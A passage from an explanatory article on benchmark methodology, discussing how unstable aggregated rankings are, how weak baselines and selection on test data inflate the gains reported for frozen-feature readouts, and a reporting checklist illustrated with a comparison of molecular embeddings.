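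Adding more varied tasks doesn't make the overall ranking more stable. Zhang and Hardt tested this on seven benchmarks that average scores, including VTAB and the text benchmark MTEB. Replacing half of a task's labels at random would roughly halve the gaps between models without changing their expected order, so the task would count about half as much in the average. They searched for the amount of label noise in each task that would change the overall ranking most. Benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently had more pairs of models that could swap places (a correlation of 0.96). On SuperGLUE, where the tasks rank models similarly, 12% of pairs could swap, compared with 54% on the much more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

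These are again worst cases, since nearly all of a task's labels could become random. But they are a good reason not to combine satellite maps, molecules and chest scans into one score. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation, the research group behind the study, measures how much rankings differ across a benchmark's tasks and how easily the overall ranking changes.

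The number of tasks in a comparison is a poor guide to how much information they add. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 16 AI agent systems on 5,896 tasks, such as searching the web or finding security flaws. One factor explained 67.1% of the variance in scores on whole benchmarks but only 32.0% on individual tasks. A few tasks chosen after the results were known ranked the systems almost exactly as the full benchmark did for WideSearch (a rank correlation of 0.99), but less closely for CyberGym (0.75), so CyberGym's tasks were less interchangeable.

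### A stricter comparison on 95 datasets

*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) shows how much a careful choice of baseline can matter. The study tests one readout on images, audio, speech, text, molecules, time series and tables. A small network first moves the examples of each class closer together, and then TabICL, a pretrained classifier for tables, makes the predictions. Lafrance compares this readout with the strongest tuned lightweight method on the same features, usually a linear probe or boosted trees, and reports results against fine-tuned encoders separately.

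An earlier version used an untuned linear probe as the baseline and reported gains of around 41 points on three sets of audio features. On recordings of city noise, the probe was about 55% accurate and the new readout about 97%. Tuned boosted trees reached about 90% on the same features, so most of the apparent gain came from the weak baseline. On a set of environmental sounds, a tuned baseline cut the gain from about 41 points to 18.7.

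Lafrance also separates selection on test data from selection on validation data. The readout has two optional parts, which gives four versions. When the version is chosen on test data, the readout wins or ties on 33 of the 35 datasets in the main comparison (94.3%). When it is chosen on validation data, the readout wins or ties on 27 (77.1%), and only this lower figure describes what a user can expect. A plain logistic regression wins or ties on 18.

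Most of the successes are ties, meaning differences of at most one point. A copy of the baseline would win or tie on every dataset, so the success rate is evidence that the readout is adequate, but not that it is better than the baseline. Lafrance makes this distinction clear, classing 30 of the 35 datasets as practically equal and five as real improvements, with an average gain of 12.6 points.

One of those five improvements, on spoken commands, is listed as a gain of 9.6 points but counts as a loss when the version is chosen on validation data, so the gain seems to depend on choosing the version on the test set. The study also counts each pairing of a data source with a feature extractor as a separate dataset, so the five improvements come from only three collections of recordings.

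Only 18 of the 95 datasets use embeddings from a pretrained encoder, and only one of the five improvements is among them. Sixty of the datasets are ordinary tables that Lafrance used as a second test, and many of the other 35 use handcrafted features. Every comparison keeps the features fixed, so the study provides evidence about readouts but does not show whether embeddings are better than handcrafted features.

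Lafrance also trained a rule to predict which datasets would improve. It was right on 54 of the 59 tables with complete results, one fewer than always predicting "no improvement" would have been. It identified only one of the four tables that did improve, and Lafrance acknowledges that this is too few for the rule to be useful in finding such cases.

Fine-tuned encoders usually gave better results than the new readout but took longer to train. According to the abstract, the readout typically trained 4 to 200 times faster, but individual timings range from 1.1 times faster on a molecular task to more than 9,000 times faster on an audio task. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the frozen features. Fine-tuning time includes running the encoder, so a fair comparison should add the single encoder pass that produces the features to the frozen method's total.

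### A template with one example filled in

The table lists what a report on frozen features should contain and why. The last column gives each item for Praski and colleagues' comparison of CheMeleon with ECFP.

| Entry | Reason | CheMeleon against ECFP |
|---|---|---|
| Score on every task, with its uncertainty | An average can hide a large loss, and small test sets give noisy scores | 25 datasets, with a mean AUC of 82.1% against 81.0%; no definite advantage on external datasets |
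| Tuned handcrafted, from-scratch and fine-tuned baselines | Weak or missing baselines make pretraining look more useful than it is | Four fingerprints; no from-scratch or fine-tuned networks |
| Equal tuning effort | Extra tuning can raise a score even if the features are no better | Same readout tuning for all features; best version of each model chosen on the benchmark |
| Several label counts and readouts | Either can reverse a ranking | Three readouts; no series of label counts |
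| Splits that match the intended use | Close relatives of the test examples raise scores that won't hold for new cases | Separate scaffolds, as for new families of molecules |
| Overlap check against pretraining data | Freezing an encoder does not remove leaked labels | No laboratory results in pretraining; some test molecules possible |
| Losses as well as wins | A combined win-or-tie rate can consist almost entirely of ties | 12 wins, 11 ties, 2 losses |
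| Cost, including the encoder pass | If two methods tie, the cheaper one is usually preferable | Far less computation for ECFP |

The reported uncertainty should include variation from the choice of training and test data as well as from random initialization. Dehghani and colleagues cite evidence that how the data is split contributes more variation than any other source, and they recommend that benchmarks provide several fixed splits. When the task is to map a new region, each split also needs a buffer between the training and test areas.

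Equal effort is hard to define when one method has many settings and another has few. Reporting the number of settings tried and the computing time spent on each method at least lets readers judge how equal the effort was. This information would have helped readers assess the DNA comparison, where Xu and colleagues took the pretrained models' scores from other papers.

Praski and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they wanted to measure what the embeddings themselves contain and expected large models to overfit the smaller datasets. That design is sensible for comparing encoders, but a company with thousands of measurements would still need to test a fine-tuned CheMeleon before choosing a model.

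For a laboratory with 20 measurements, the bigger gap is the lack of tests at different label counts. Wijaya and Babaei's results suggest that neither method would help much at that size, but those results come from regression tasks, and all 25 datasets here involve classification. The most useful addition would therefore be a direct test of CheMeleon and ECFP with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels.
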